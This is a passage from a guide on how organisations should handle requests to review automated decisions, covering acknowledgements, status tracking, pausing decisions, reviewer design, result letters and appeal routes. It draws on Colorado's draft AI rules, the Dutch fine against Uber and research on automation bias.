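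It is less clear how much of the increase in formal cases comes from AI. Claims against employers rose by 39% in a year, and judges warned that AI was adding to their volume and complexity, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. But judges described the evidence on complexity as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). Complaints to the Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes the rise to housing reform and greater awareness of rights as well as AI.

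Guy and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that a higher caseload can indicate better access, although a sudden rise can strain an institution. Some of the new requests will come from people who previously had a good case but could not write the letter. Organisations will need to plan staffing for these requests, but can control their length more easily than their number. People send 11-page letters when they don't know which fact will matter. Both people and chatbots have much less reason to write an essay when the form shows the recorded three months and asks whether they are right.

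### Help that may count as legal advice

In most US states, only licensed lawyers may practise law, which can include advising someone on how the law applies to their case. States define the practice of law differently, and how these rules apply to AI tools is unsettled. England and Wales are more permissive because anyone can give general legal advice, though certain work, such as conducting a court case, is reserved for authorised people.

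Helping the warehouse worker write "you left out my old jobs" is unlikely to count as legal advice in either country, because he is stating a fact to a company and the helper is recording it. Telling him that the rejection broke discrimination law and that he should sue is much closer to legal advice. An adviser or a tool can safely explain how to request a review, what the notice means and which documents might help, and refer legal questions to a lawyer.

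These restrictions protect people from confident but incompetent advice. DoNotPay, an American company, advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. Under an order finalised in 2025, the Federal Trade Commission made it pay $193,000 for misleading advertising, not for practising law without a licence. Strict rules can also leave people without help, because many who cannot use a chatbot's advice will not get a lawyer's instead. It makes sense to be strict where a mistake is hard to undo. A worker can follow a clumsy review request with a better one, but if a tool tells him to wait for the company's answer, he could miss the deadline for a discrimination claim.

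## Confirming the request and tracking its progress

When the applicant presses "Send my request" on the evening of 4 March, the next screen should confirm that the company has received it, and the company should email her the same confirmation. The August draft of Colorado's rules, which the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published for comment, would have allowed the company to send only a two-line email on the tenth day, 14 March, eight days before the interviews began.

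A more useful acknowledgement might read:

> We have your request to look again at our decision of 1 March 2027 about the Scheduling Coordinator job. Your reference is R4172.
>
> You told us: "You left out my last job, November 2025 to September 2026. It's on my application." You asked us to change your experience from 4 months to 15.
>
> First we will check your record against your application. Then a person who did not make the first decision will look at your application again.
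>
> You will hear from us by Friday 19 March. By law we must answer by 18 April.
>
> You do not need to send anything else. If you want to, reply to this email by 12 March.
>
> We are keeping an interview place for you until we have answered.
>
> If we need to phone, we will call after 5pm. See where your request has got to: (personal link). Or call us: (toll-free number)

The reference lets her phone without explaining everything again, so it should be short enough to read aloud. The copy of her words lets her catch a mistake and protects her if the company later treats her message only as a data correction. For a decision about health or debt, the copy should be behind the link.

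The company should give the deadline as a calendar date, because "within 45 days" makes her count from a day she may not be sure of. It should give both 19 March and 18 April, even though two dates are slightly harder to read than one. If it gave only 18 April, its staff would probably work to that date and miss the interviews. If it gave only 19 March, she wouldn't know when a late answer became unlawful.

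Software can send this email, but should do so only once the request is in a reviewer's queue and somebody is responsible for it. Otherwise a company could confirm requests that nobody will act on, as PlayOn might have done with its opt-outs. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary of the August draft, lists routing, scheduling and customer-service triage among the functions the draft excluded. Automatic receipts and assignments should therefore be safe. Software that scored requests by their chance of success would be riskier, because the draft also banned covered tools from assisting in the review.

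### A status for each stage

After the acknowledgement, the applicant mainly needs to know whether she has to do anything and when she will hear. Six statuses cover nearly every request:

| Status | Who acts next | What the applicant sees | The clock | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | The company assigns a reviewer | "We have your request. A reviewer will start by 9 March." | Starts when the request arrives | The acknowledgement |
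| More information needed | The applicant | "Please send a payslip from your last job by 12 March. We are carrying on with the rest." | Keeps running | What the company needs, why, and what it will do without it |
| Under review | The reviewer | "A person began looking at your application on 9 March. You will hear by 19 March." | Keeps running | A note that the review has begun, and another if the date moves |
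| Decided | The company carries out the result | "We have changed our decision. We are booking your interview." | Stops when the company sends the result | The result and the reasons |
| Closed | Nobody | "You had your interview on 23 March," or "You withdrew your request on 10 March." | Stays stopped | Why the request is closed and how to reopen it |
| Escalated | A senior manager or an outside body | "We missed our date. The head of recruitment now has your request and will write by 22 March." | The original clock keeps running; an outside body sets its own | Who has the case and when they will reply |

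The August draft counted 45 days from receipt of a review request and did not stop the count for missing documents. This deadline is easy to get wrong because many customer service systems stop counting while they wait for the customer. UK law allows something similar for some requests for personal data, when the organisation needs the person to clarify what they want. Under the August draft, a company that asked for a payslip on day 40 would have five days left, so companies should read each request in the first few days and ask for everything they need at once.

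If the payslip never comes, the reviewer should decide on the available evidence, which in this case includes an application that already lists the missing job. Closing the request for lack of a reply would repeat Ford's mistake.

"Decided" and "Closed" need to be separate statuses because a decision in someone's favour can fail to be carried out. A reviewer might agree that the applicant should have an interview, and the recruiter might never book it. Keeping the case open until the interview has taken place makes someone responsible for noticing if it doesn't happen.

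A request should become "Escalated" automatically when the company misses its date. The status also applies when the applicant disputes the result or the closure of her request. The August draft partly covered this for requests to see or correct data. An organisation that refused such a request had to explain how to appeal and give its grounds, such as being unable to confirm the person's identity or having a documented belief that the request was fraudulent.

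SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, objected to the appeal in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026). It said that the draft took this step from Colorado's general privacy law and that the new act creates no right to appeal a refused request. SIFMA may be right about the act, but having a second person read a refusal takes little work and would catch some requests that a junior employee had misread.

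SIFMA also asked for flexibility to run one central system for intake and review, because a bank would otherwise have to build a process for each product. The request is reasonable, and the six statuses suit a central system because they work equally well for a closed account and a refused loan. A dated log of every status change would also supply some of the records the August draft required, which included the times of each review.

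The Data Rights Protocol, a technical standard that Consumer Reports helped develop, has a comparable set of statuses. It lets a person's representative use software to send data requests to companies and track them. Each request is open, in progress, fulfilled, denied, revoked or expired. The status can include a reason code, such as one showing that the company still needs to verify the person or found no record of them. The protocol also has a field for the date by which the person should expect an answer.

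These statuses work well for a request to delete data, which a company either carries out or refuses. They fit human review less well. If a reviewer reads the whole file and confirms the rejection, the company has fulfilled the request, but "fulfilled" would confuse someone who has just lost. "Denied" would wrongly suggest that nobody had reviewed the case. "Decided", followed by the result, avoids both problems.

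The protocol's "expired" status also suits review requests poorly. It covers cases such as a person not verifying their identity in time, so a company that copied it could drop a good objection because the person hadn't read an email. But the expected date and the reason codes are worth borrowing. An adviser with thirty clients could use software to collect them from every organisation and list the cases by deadline.

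### What people gain from seeing progress

The best-known evidence on showing people the work behind a service comes from Boston. *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Ryan Buell, Ethan Porter and Michael Norton, 2021) studied an app that residents used to report problems such as potholes and graffiti. City workers could send back a photograph of the repair. Residents who received photographs submitted about 60% more requests over roughly the following year than those who did not. The city did not assign photographs at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

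In the researchers' other experiments, people who saw the city's work trusted the government more, but the effect was weaker when the display showed a growing backlog. An organisation with a long queue of reviews may therefore gain less trust by showing that queue. If it hides the queue, though, people will find out when their dates pass, so it would do better to give a later date that it can keep.

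A pothole also differs from a rejection because everyone involved wants it filled. Earlier experiments by Buell and Norton, published in 2011 as *The Labor Illusion*, are closer in that they included disappointing results. People who watched a travel website list the airlines it was searching valued the service more, and some preferred a slower search that displayed the work over an instant one. With a simulated dating site, however, seeing the effort did not make up for a poor match. A progress page may therefore make the wait easier for the applicant without making a second rejection more welcome.

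The participants in the 2011 experiments were reacting to a display, so a company could easily mislead people by animating a progress bar while their requests sat untouched. Each status should change only when a member of staff has done something, such as opening the file.

Two public services show what to put on such a page. In 2018 the US Department of Veterans Affairs launched an online tool for veterans who were appealing benefit decisions, a process that often took years. It shows the stage an appeal has reached and what happens next. For appeals waiting for a judge, it can also show how many others are ahead. That number is useful when a queue moves in order, but it would mislead the applicant, because her request should be reviewed before those that have no interview date.

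In Britain, HM Courts & Tribunals Service lets people who are appealing benefit decisions follow the appeal online and get updates by text or email. The government department that made the decision has to respond to the appeal first, and the service has a separate status for an overdue response. A company should also have a status for overdue reviews. If the page still shows "Under review" the day after the deadline, the applicant can't tell whether the company is late or has forgotten her request.

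The evidence from both services shows what people want to know more clearly than how much tracking helps them, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the status page on worry or on the number of phone calls.

The US tax agency's refund tracker, "Where's My Refund?", illustrates the trouble with vague statuses. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency, criticised the tracker in its report for 2021 because it often could not show why a refund was late or when it would arrive. The agency received about 282 million calls that year, and its staff answered roughly 11% of them. The tracker accounts for only some of the calls, since many callers were asking about pandemic payments and other matters. But someone who has seen only "still processing" for ten weeks has good reason to call, because they have learned nothing about the delay.

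David Maister's essay *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* (1985) offers an explanation for the worry, proposing that waits feel longer when people don't know how long they will last or why they are waiting. Maister drew more on observation than experiment, but his idea fits the experiences of patients in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups who could not get their calls returned, and of the many volunteers in Consumer Reports' opt-out study who were still waiting or unsure what had happened to their requests.

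A status of "Processing" could mean that a reviewer has the file open or that nobody has looked at it. The company can instead state who has the request, what they are doing and the next date. It should write to the applicant only when one of these changes, though in a review that takes the full 45 days, one message halfway through is worth sending if it confirms the date.

The warehouse worker needs the same information in another way. Because he shares his phone, a text should say only that there is news and give a number to call. The person who answers must see the same status page as everyone else. If the worker has named an adviser, the adviser should get the messages too.

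### Pausing the decision

A pause helps most when the organisation is about to take away something the person already has. Suppose a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease because of a wrong record. If somebody else has moved in by the time a reviewer agrees with the tenant, the landlord cannot give her the flat back. If the landlord lets her stay for the 45 days of the review, the mistake is easy to correct.

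American courts have dealt with this question for decades in cases about public benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state had to give people on welfare a hearing before it stopped their payments, since they might have nothing to live on while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of an error and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. These rulings bind only public bodies, but the same considerations are a sensible guide for private employers and landlords too.

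Let *p* be the chance that the review will change the decision, *H* the harm if a wrong decision takes effect in the meantime, and *C* the harm from delaying a correct one. As a rough guide, a pause is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose an agency plans to end a household's energy subsidy of $300 a month. Delaying the cutoff for 45 days would cost the agency about $450. If losing the subsidy by mistake would cost the household $3,000 in arrears and reconnection fees, the agency should delay the cutoff whenever the chance of a changed decision is above 13%. These figures are invented, but many of the appeals in the insurance data had success rates far above 13%. Recovering the $450 from families who lose would lower the agency's cost, but it would also frighten some families out of requesting a review.

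What a pause can do depends on the decision:

| Decision | What a pause would mean | Where it reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a benefit, tenancy or job | The person keeps it until the result | The benefit has stopped or a new tenant has moved in |
| Sending a debt to collectors | The organisation keeps the debt and does not chase it | Another company already owns the debt |
| Refusing a loan | The lender keeps its offer terms open | The house that the loan was for has sold |
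| Rejecting a job applicant | The employer keeps an interview place or delays its offer | Somebody else has accepted the job |
| Suspending an account for suspected fraud | The person regains limited use | Other people could lose money |

To pause a refusal, the company only has to keep the applicant in the running, not grant her request or hire her. It could interview everyone else on 22 March as planned and leave one slot free. Delaying the whole recruitment for her would be unfair to the other candidates and is seldom necessary.

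If another candidate has already accepted the job, a pause is impossible, and the acknowledgement should say so. The review is still worth doing, because a reviewer who finds the error can offer the applicant an interview for the next similar vacancy and correct the record before the tool ranks her again. But the company should not describe this as a full remedy, because she has lost the job she applied for.

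The August draft required an organisation to pause an adverse outcome "where possible" during a human review and while it corrected wrong data that the tool had considered. The correction rule applied to "incorrect" data, so a company could argue that it had nothing to pause until it agreed that there was a mistake. A person who asked for both a correction and a review, as the applicant did, would not have had this problem.

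The requirement to pause "where possible" was demanding. Read literally, it would have made an employer leave a job open for six weeks if it could, whatever the cost. Elsewhere, the draft excused organisations from duties that were not "feasible" or "commercially reasonable". It listed factors for deciding what was commercially reasonable, but none for the pause. The attorney general may not have meant the phrase literally, but companies would have had to guess.

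SIFMA argued that the state could not require organisations to pause a decision while they handle a request for correction or review. The act lets people make these requests but does not require a pause. The department has the power to clarify and implement the act, so in SIFMA's view a duty to pause would be a new obligation that only the legislature could create. It asked the department to remove or narrow the duty, or to identify the part of the act that supports it. But it welcomed the 10-day and 45-day limits because financial firms already work to similar ones.

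This objection is serious because the act doesn't mention a pause. The best reply is that the act provides for "reconsideration", and nobody can meaningfully reconsider whether to renew a lease once the flat is no longer available. A rule that keeps the decision reversible could fairly count as implementing that provision. The reply is weaker for decisions that the organisation can easily undo later. A shop that wrongly refuses a customer a store card in March, for example, can issue one just as easily in May. A duty limited to cases where the harm would otherwise be permanent would have been easier to defend.

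Thornhill's comment on the October draft, as Contestability summarises it, proposed something close to this: protection against "avoidable harm" during the review.

In this part of the process, a team should first check whether the adopted text includes the pause, because the objection was about whether the duty could exist at all. It should not rely on the August wording to tell people that Colorado law has paused their decision.

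An organisation can offer a pause voluntarily, and it should do so routinely for some decisions, most obviously dismissals. Ogletree, an employment law firm, thought that dismissals could well trigger the draft's presumption in favour of human review, because they threaten a person's livelihood. SIFMA wanted that presumption limited to needs such as food, shelter, clothing and medical care. Whichever view is right, keeping someone on the payroll for three weeks is simpler than rehiring them after they have taken another job. If there is a safety concern, the employer can keep paying them without having them at work.

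Some people will ask for a review only to gain time. A tenant with no real objection could stay for another 45 days. The landlord's best protection is to review the case quickly, since the pause ends with the result. Pausing therefore also gives the landlord a reason to avoid delay. Without a pause, the tenant may lose her home during a slow review, while the landlord loses nothing by waiting.

The person who opens the request should be able to pause the decision that day. If they have to ask a committee first, the decision may take effect before the committee responds. They also have to tell everyone who could carry out the decision, such as the payroll office or a debt collector, because a note in the review system won't stop a collector from phoning. Some of those people work for other organisations. A health insurer cannot order a hospital to stop chasing a bill, but the patient can show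 the hospital an acknowledgement that says when the answer is due and ask it to wait.

### The applicant's dates

The adopted rules kept the 10-day and 45-day limits. The first column of dates below shows the longest lawful timetable, assuming the applicant takes five days to respond to the notice. The second shows the timetable of the company in the example, which planned around its interviews.

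| Event | Company uses all its time | Company plans around the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Decision notice | 31 March | 3 March |
| Request | 5 April | 4 March |
| Acknowledgement | 15 April | 4 March |
| Result | 20 May | 19 March |
| Days from decision to result | 80 | 18 |

In the slower timetable, the interviews start on 22 March, nine days before the applicant receives her notice. Even a legally required pause could not help her, because it would start only when she makes her request on 5 April. By then, 35 of the 80 days have passed. The pause would cover only the remaining 45, when the company has probably already chosen someone.

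The date of the notice therefore matters more to a job applicant than the pause does. A company that cannot send notices within a few days could delay its offer until rejected candidates have had time to respond.

The faster timetable leaves the reviewer about two weeks, which is plenty of time to check two employment dates. The legal deadlines still apply, and for a request made on 4 March they fall on 14 March and 18 April, both Sundays. Weekends probably count, because the August draft used "business days" for some other requests but "days" for these. The company should set its reminders for the Friday before each deadline.

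## Carrying out the review and reporting the result

On 9 March, a company reviewer who took no part in the first decision opens the applicant's request. He has until 19 March to answer her. If he first sees a low rank and the word "rejected", he may look for reasons to agree with the rejection.

### Why reviewers agree with the tool

People tend to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The most experienced group read 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

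Explanations can make this worse. In another experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-understand explanation. A line such as "ranked low: 4 months of experience" is that kind of explanation, so the reviewer should read the application before seeing it.

Reviewers also think about what their employer wants. The European Commission's research service ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. EDPS reports that the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

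Heavy workloads and pressure from managers can also prevent staff from reviewing decisions properly. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's robo-debt scheme, many staff responsible for checking debt notices sent them out without a proper review, partly because managers had set volume targets.

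Most of this research concerns people who see an output before a decision takes effect. Reviewers handling a request are in a better position because the requester has told them where the mistake might be. But changing the decision means telling colleagues they got it wrong. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

### The reviewer's file

The company can reduce the problem by controlling when the reviewer sees the AI's decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by having them decide first and then showing them the suggestion. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so a company that adopts one should expect some complaints from reviewers.

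For the applicant's request, the file could open in this order:

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What he writes down |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Her own words, any evidence, and the date of the first interview | Each ground she gave |
| The source records | Her application of 12 February and the written requirements for the job | What the records show on each ground |
| His own view | Nothing new | Whether he would interview her, and why |
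| The system's output | The four months, her rank, the main factors behind it, the tool's known limits and any notes by the recruiter | Where the output differs from his view, and the likely cause |
| The decision | Everything | The result, the reasons, the remedy and any fault in the tool |

He can't avoid knowing part of the output, because he knows that the company rejected her and her request mentions the four months. But he counts fifteen months for himself before he sees the rank.

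The reviewer should read the application itself, which is the source record, even though a member of staff has already corrected the database entry to fifteen months. He should also avoid relying on an AI summary, even where no rule like Colorado's forbids it, because the summary might also leave out the earlier job, and he would then miss the error.

The tool's known limits come late in the file because they are more useful for explaining a discrepancy than for finding one. If the supplier's documents state that the tool counts only current jobs, the reviewer can explain the missing eleven months in one line. If the documents don't mention this, he has found a fault that the supplier needs to know about.

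Once the reviewer has formed his own view, he can reasonably change four months to fifteen and run the tool again as a check. If he reported the new rank without first forming a view, the tool would be making the decision again. It could also reread the application and repeat its count of four months.

A decision that rests on a prediction is harder to review. Suppose a lender's model estimates that a customer has a 30% chance of missing payments. The reviewer can't be expected to work out a better percentage in his head, but he can check the data the model used, consider facts it did not have, such as a new job, and ask whether the lender has lent to customers in similar circumstances.

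### Standards for a meaningful review

The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" in the act. The organisation must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the review, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the principal factors that produced it. The organisation does not have to show the reviewer source code or model weights.

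It is hard to prove that a reviewer did not simply accept the tool's output, because one who reads everything and agrees with the tool reaches the same result as one who clicks "confirm" after ten seconds. If the reviewer has to record his own view before the software shows him the rank, the company will have some evidence that he judged the case himself. The company should also ask for written reasons whether he changes the decision or confirms it. If only a change needs an explanation, a busy reviewer will be inclined to confirm.

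The definition does not require a new reviewer, any contact with the affected person, or reasons for the result. Under the definition alone, the recruiter who skipped the applicant's file could open it, reconsider without contacting her, and send her a one-word answer. The attorney general's rules may add to this, but a good process needs all three whether or not they do.

European regulators have developed their standards for human involvement mostly to decide when a decision no longer counts as solely automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that guidelines from 2017, which the EU's data protection authorities still use, require human involvement to be more than a "token review". In the UK, the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection has required reviewers to weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available data and any additional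 factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the AP argued in its draft that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. The second requirement is useful because it covers assessors' conduct as well as their formal authority, which the Polish advisers had.

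The EDPS adopts four conditions from academic work on human oversight. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS offers these conditions as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law, and had live monitoring in mind more than review on request. The conditions still cover two things that the legal definitions mostly neglect.

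The reviewer needs a practical way to change the decision. Recruitment software may not let anyone move a candidate from the bottom of a ranked list to the interview list, even if the reviewer has the authority to do so. The reviewer's intentions also matter. A reviewer whose bonus depends on closing requests quickly has a reason to confirm decisions, however well the company has trained him.

Reviewers are also less free to overturn a decision when they fear being punished for it. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding the systems' decisions. Any employer could add the same protection to its own policy.

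### The Uber fine

The AP's fine of €824,990,000 against Uber is the largest penalty so far for making automated decisions without human involvement. The AP dated its decision 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later.

The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. Suspected fraud could mean taking a needless detour to raise the fare, or accepting trips without intending to complete them. If ratings stayed low, the software deactivated accounts permanently, according to the Dutch data protection authority (AP).

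The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It reached the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, sets out the AP's main reasoning. The AP found that the deactivations were automated decisions because there was a "complete absence of human intervention", and that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It says that Uber has since stopped both violations.

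Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." European regulators interpret the GDPR as prohibiting solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The right to human intervention is an extra safeguard for decisions that meet one of these conditions. If a company's automated decisions meet none of them, letting people appeal afterwards doesn't make the decisions lawful.

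Uber disputes the decision. The company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also told reporters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

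Uber also said that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is not the total number affected, which the AP has not published. The fine comes to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, so the fine could still be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites an analysis that found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies.

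The two sides disagree about whether a person looked at the permanent deactivations, which good records could show. A company in that position needs a dated note for each case of what the reviewer read and concluded. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on an earlier case about drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved in the process, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had.

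The law behind the fine may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. For drivers and couriers, however, the Platform Work Directive is stricter than the GDPR, because it requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account.

### Who should review, and how

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Miller, Velloso and their colleague Senuri Wijenayake ran a choice experiment to find out what kind of review people would want. Participants repeatedly chose between hypothetical review processes that differed in who carried out the review, how they conducted it and how long it took. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In an accompanying survey,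 they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity, the chance to have someone fully understand their situation, and better odds of a favourable result.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, examined that last reason. They proposed that people want control over the process and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. If this is right, people prefer human reviewers partly because of a weakness, since a fluent applicant could talk a reviewer into an interview that an equally qualified but shy one would not get. This is a reason to tie every result to the person's grounds and the evidence.

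*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews with an experiment on 223 people. The experiment varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the decision-maker was. An organisation should therefore tell people who reviewed their case and what that person knows about the subject. These studies all measure perception, though, and a process that people like can still produce wrong answers.

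#### A new reviewer or the original one

The original decision-maker knows the job and the file, and can correct an obvious slip quickly. But people find an appeal to the same person less fair, and most of us dislike finding our own mistakes. A new reviewer is therefore the better default. This reviewer should not report to the original decision-maker, or they will have the same trouble as the Polish advisers.

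In the applicant's case, the original recruiter might not be impartial, even though he never formed a view of her, because he would have to admit that he stopped reading partway down the list. If the firm has nobody else to do the review, he could review her application and record his reasons in more detail.

Having a different employee review the decision solves only part of the problem. The professionals in the European Commission's experiments had not made the original decision, yet they still put the company's interests first.

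#### A fresh decision or a check for errors

A reviewer doing an error check asks whether the organisation made a mistake, while one making a fresh decision asks what the right decision is now. Australian tribunals that review government decisions on their merits make fresh decisions. They take the place of the original official and look for the correct or preferable decision.

An error check is quicker and treats people more consistently. It also suits decisions based on a simple rule, such as the store card refusal for a credit score below the threshold. But it can end too soon. The reviewer could confirm that the job applicant has fifteen months of experience, which meets the twelve-month minimum, and close the file without deciding whether to interview her.

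He therefore has to compare her with the people the company chose. Suppose it has picked eight candidates, and the least experienced of them has thirteen months. She is at least as strong on paper as that candidate, so he should give her an interview. If all eight have more than two years, he could reasonably confirm the rejection.

That second result would rest on a reason she has never heard. She might reply that she spent her fifteen months scheduling shifts for a hospital, which is harder than anything the other eight have done. A reviewer who wants to uphold a decision for a new reason should first tell the person that reason and give them a day or two to respond. Otherwise the organisation could use a fresh decision to replace a bad reason with one the person has no chance to challenge.

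A sensible approach is for the reviewer to check the errors the person alleges and make a fresh decision if any of them is real. If the person objects to the judgement instead, the reviewer can go straight to a fresh decision.

#### In writing or in conversation

Written review leaves a record, costs less and lets people answer in their own time. It also spares them an argument with an employer or a landlord. Conversation helps people who write poorly, and it brings out facts that nobody thought to put on a form, such as why a tenant apologized.

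The applicant's case needs no conversation because her application settles it. A call is worth offering when the result depends on someone's explanation or credibility, as with a driver accused of taking a detour. It is also worth offering before the reviewer confirms any decision that takes away a home or an income. After the call, the reviewer should send the person a short note of the person's account so that they can correct it.

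### The result letter

The result letter should give the outcome, an answer to each ground, what the reviewer considered, what the organisation will do as a result, and where the person can go next.

On 19 March the company could write to the applicant:

> **We have changed our decision about the Scheduling Coordinator job (R4172)**
>
> We would like to interview you on Tuesday 23 March at 5.30pm. If you cannot make that time, you can reply to this email and we will find another.
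>
> You told us: "You left out my last job, November 2025 to September 2026." You were right. The job is on your application, and our tool did not count it. You have 15 months of relevant experience, and the job requires 12. We have corrected your record.
>
> I run the team you applied to join. I read your request, your application and the applications of the people we had already chosen to interview. I did not take part in the first decision, and I looked at the tool's ranking only after I had reached my own view.
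>
> We are checking other applications for the same mistake.
>
> If anything here is wrong, or you do not receive the interview details by Monday, you can contact our head of recruitment (name, email, toll-free number). You can also complain to the Colorado attorney general (link), who can take action against us but does not decide who gets the job.
>
> (Name), Operations Manager

The letter states the outcome first because the requester will be looking for it. It also quotes her ground for review, so she can see that the company answered the objection she made. Someone with three grounds should get three answers, even if the first decided the case, because the other two might matter to an adviser or a tribunal later.

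A company's lawyers may object to "You were right." Their worry would be reasonable if the company were admitting that it broke the law, but it is admitting only that the tool missed a job listed on the form, which its own records already show.

The letter needs even more care when the answer is no. If the other candidates all had more than two years of experience, and the applicant had already had a chance to respond to that, the company could write:

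> We are not offering you an interview. You were right that we left out your last job, and we have corrected your record to 15 months, so you meet the 12-month requirement. But we have eight interview places, and everyone we chose has more than two years of experience. I read what you told us about scheduling hospital shifts. Two of the people we chose have done similar work for longer.

She may be disappointed, but she knows that the company found the error and that it no longer explains the rejection.

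The remedy should address the harm caused by a wrong decision as well as the decision itself. A driver who gets his account back after three weeks has still lost three weeks of income. The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights, or to offer adequate compensation if it can't, and to take steps to prevent similar decisions. Other organisations could consider whether to do the same before they close a case. They should also send the correction to anyone who received the wrong data, such as a credit agency, and remove any fraud flag caused by the mistake.

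### Where to go after the review

People who lose an internal review can often turn to an outside body, but the insurance figures suggest that many don't. The letter should name the body, link to it, give the deadline and explain what the body can do for them. Attaching the case file, with the request, the evidence and the reviewer's reasons, also saves them from having to assemble it again.

The usual order is internal review, then a regulator or ombudsman, and then a court. In a submission that Lyons and colleagues studied, the Law Council of Australia described a version of this order for public bodies, and internal dispute resolution followed by an independent regulator for private companies.

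Complaining to a regulator is free but may do little for the individual. The Uber drivers' complaint reached the French authority in 2020, the fine came six years later, and the money does not go to the drivers. If the applicant suspected discrimination, she could file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, normally within 300 days of the rejection.

Social media users in the EU have a quicker option, the out-of-court dispute bodies set up under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. National regulators certify these bodies as independent and expert. A user whose post a platform has removed, or whose report it has rejected, can choose any certified body that handles that kind of dispute, without first finishing the platform's internal complaint process. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It can charge users no more than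 a nominal fee, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds any fee the user paid.

These bodies can't impose a binding decision. The platform must engage with them in good faith, but it can decline to restore the post. Early experience suggests that platforms do not always cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had ruled against platforms in most of its first decisions, many of them by default because the platform had not supplied the content in dispute. Those default rulings don't show that the original decisions were wrong.

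Even so, the user gets an independent answer within months and without a lawyer, which few rejected job applicants or tenants can expect. Article 20 requires platforms to give reasons when they answer an internal complaint and to tell the user about these bodies, so every result letter should link to them. It also requires qualified staff to supervise the answers and doesn't let platforms leave them to software alone.

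## Testing the flow, measuring it and planning its capacity

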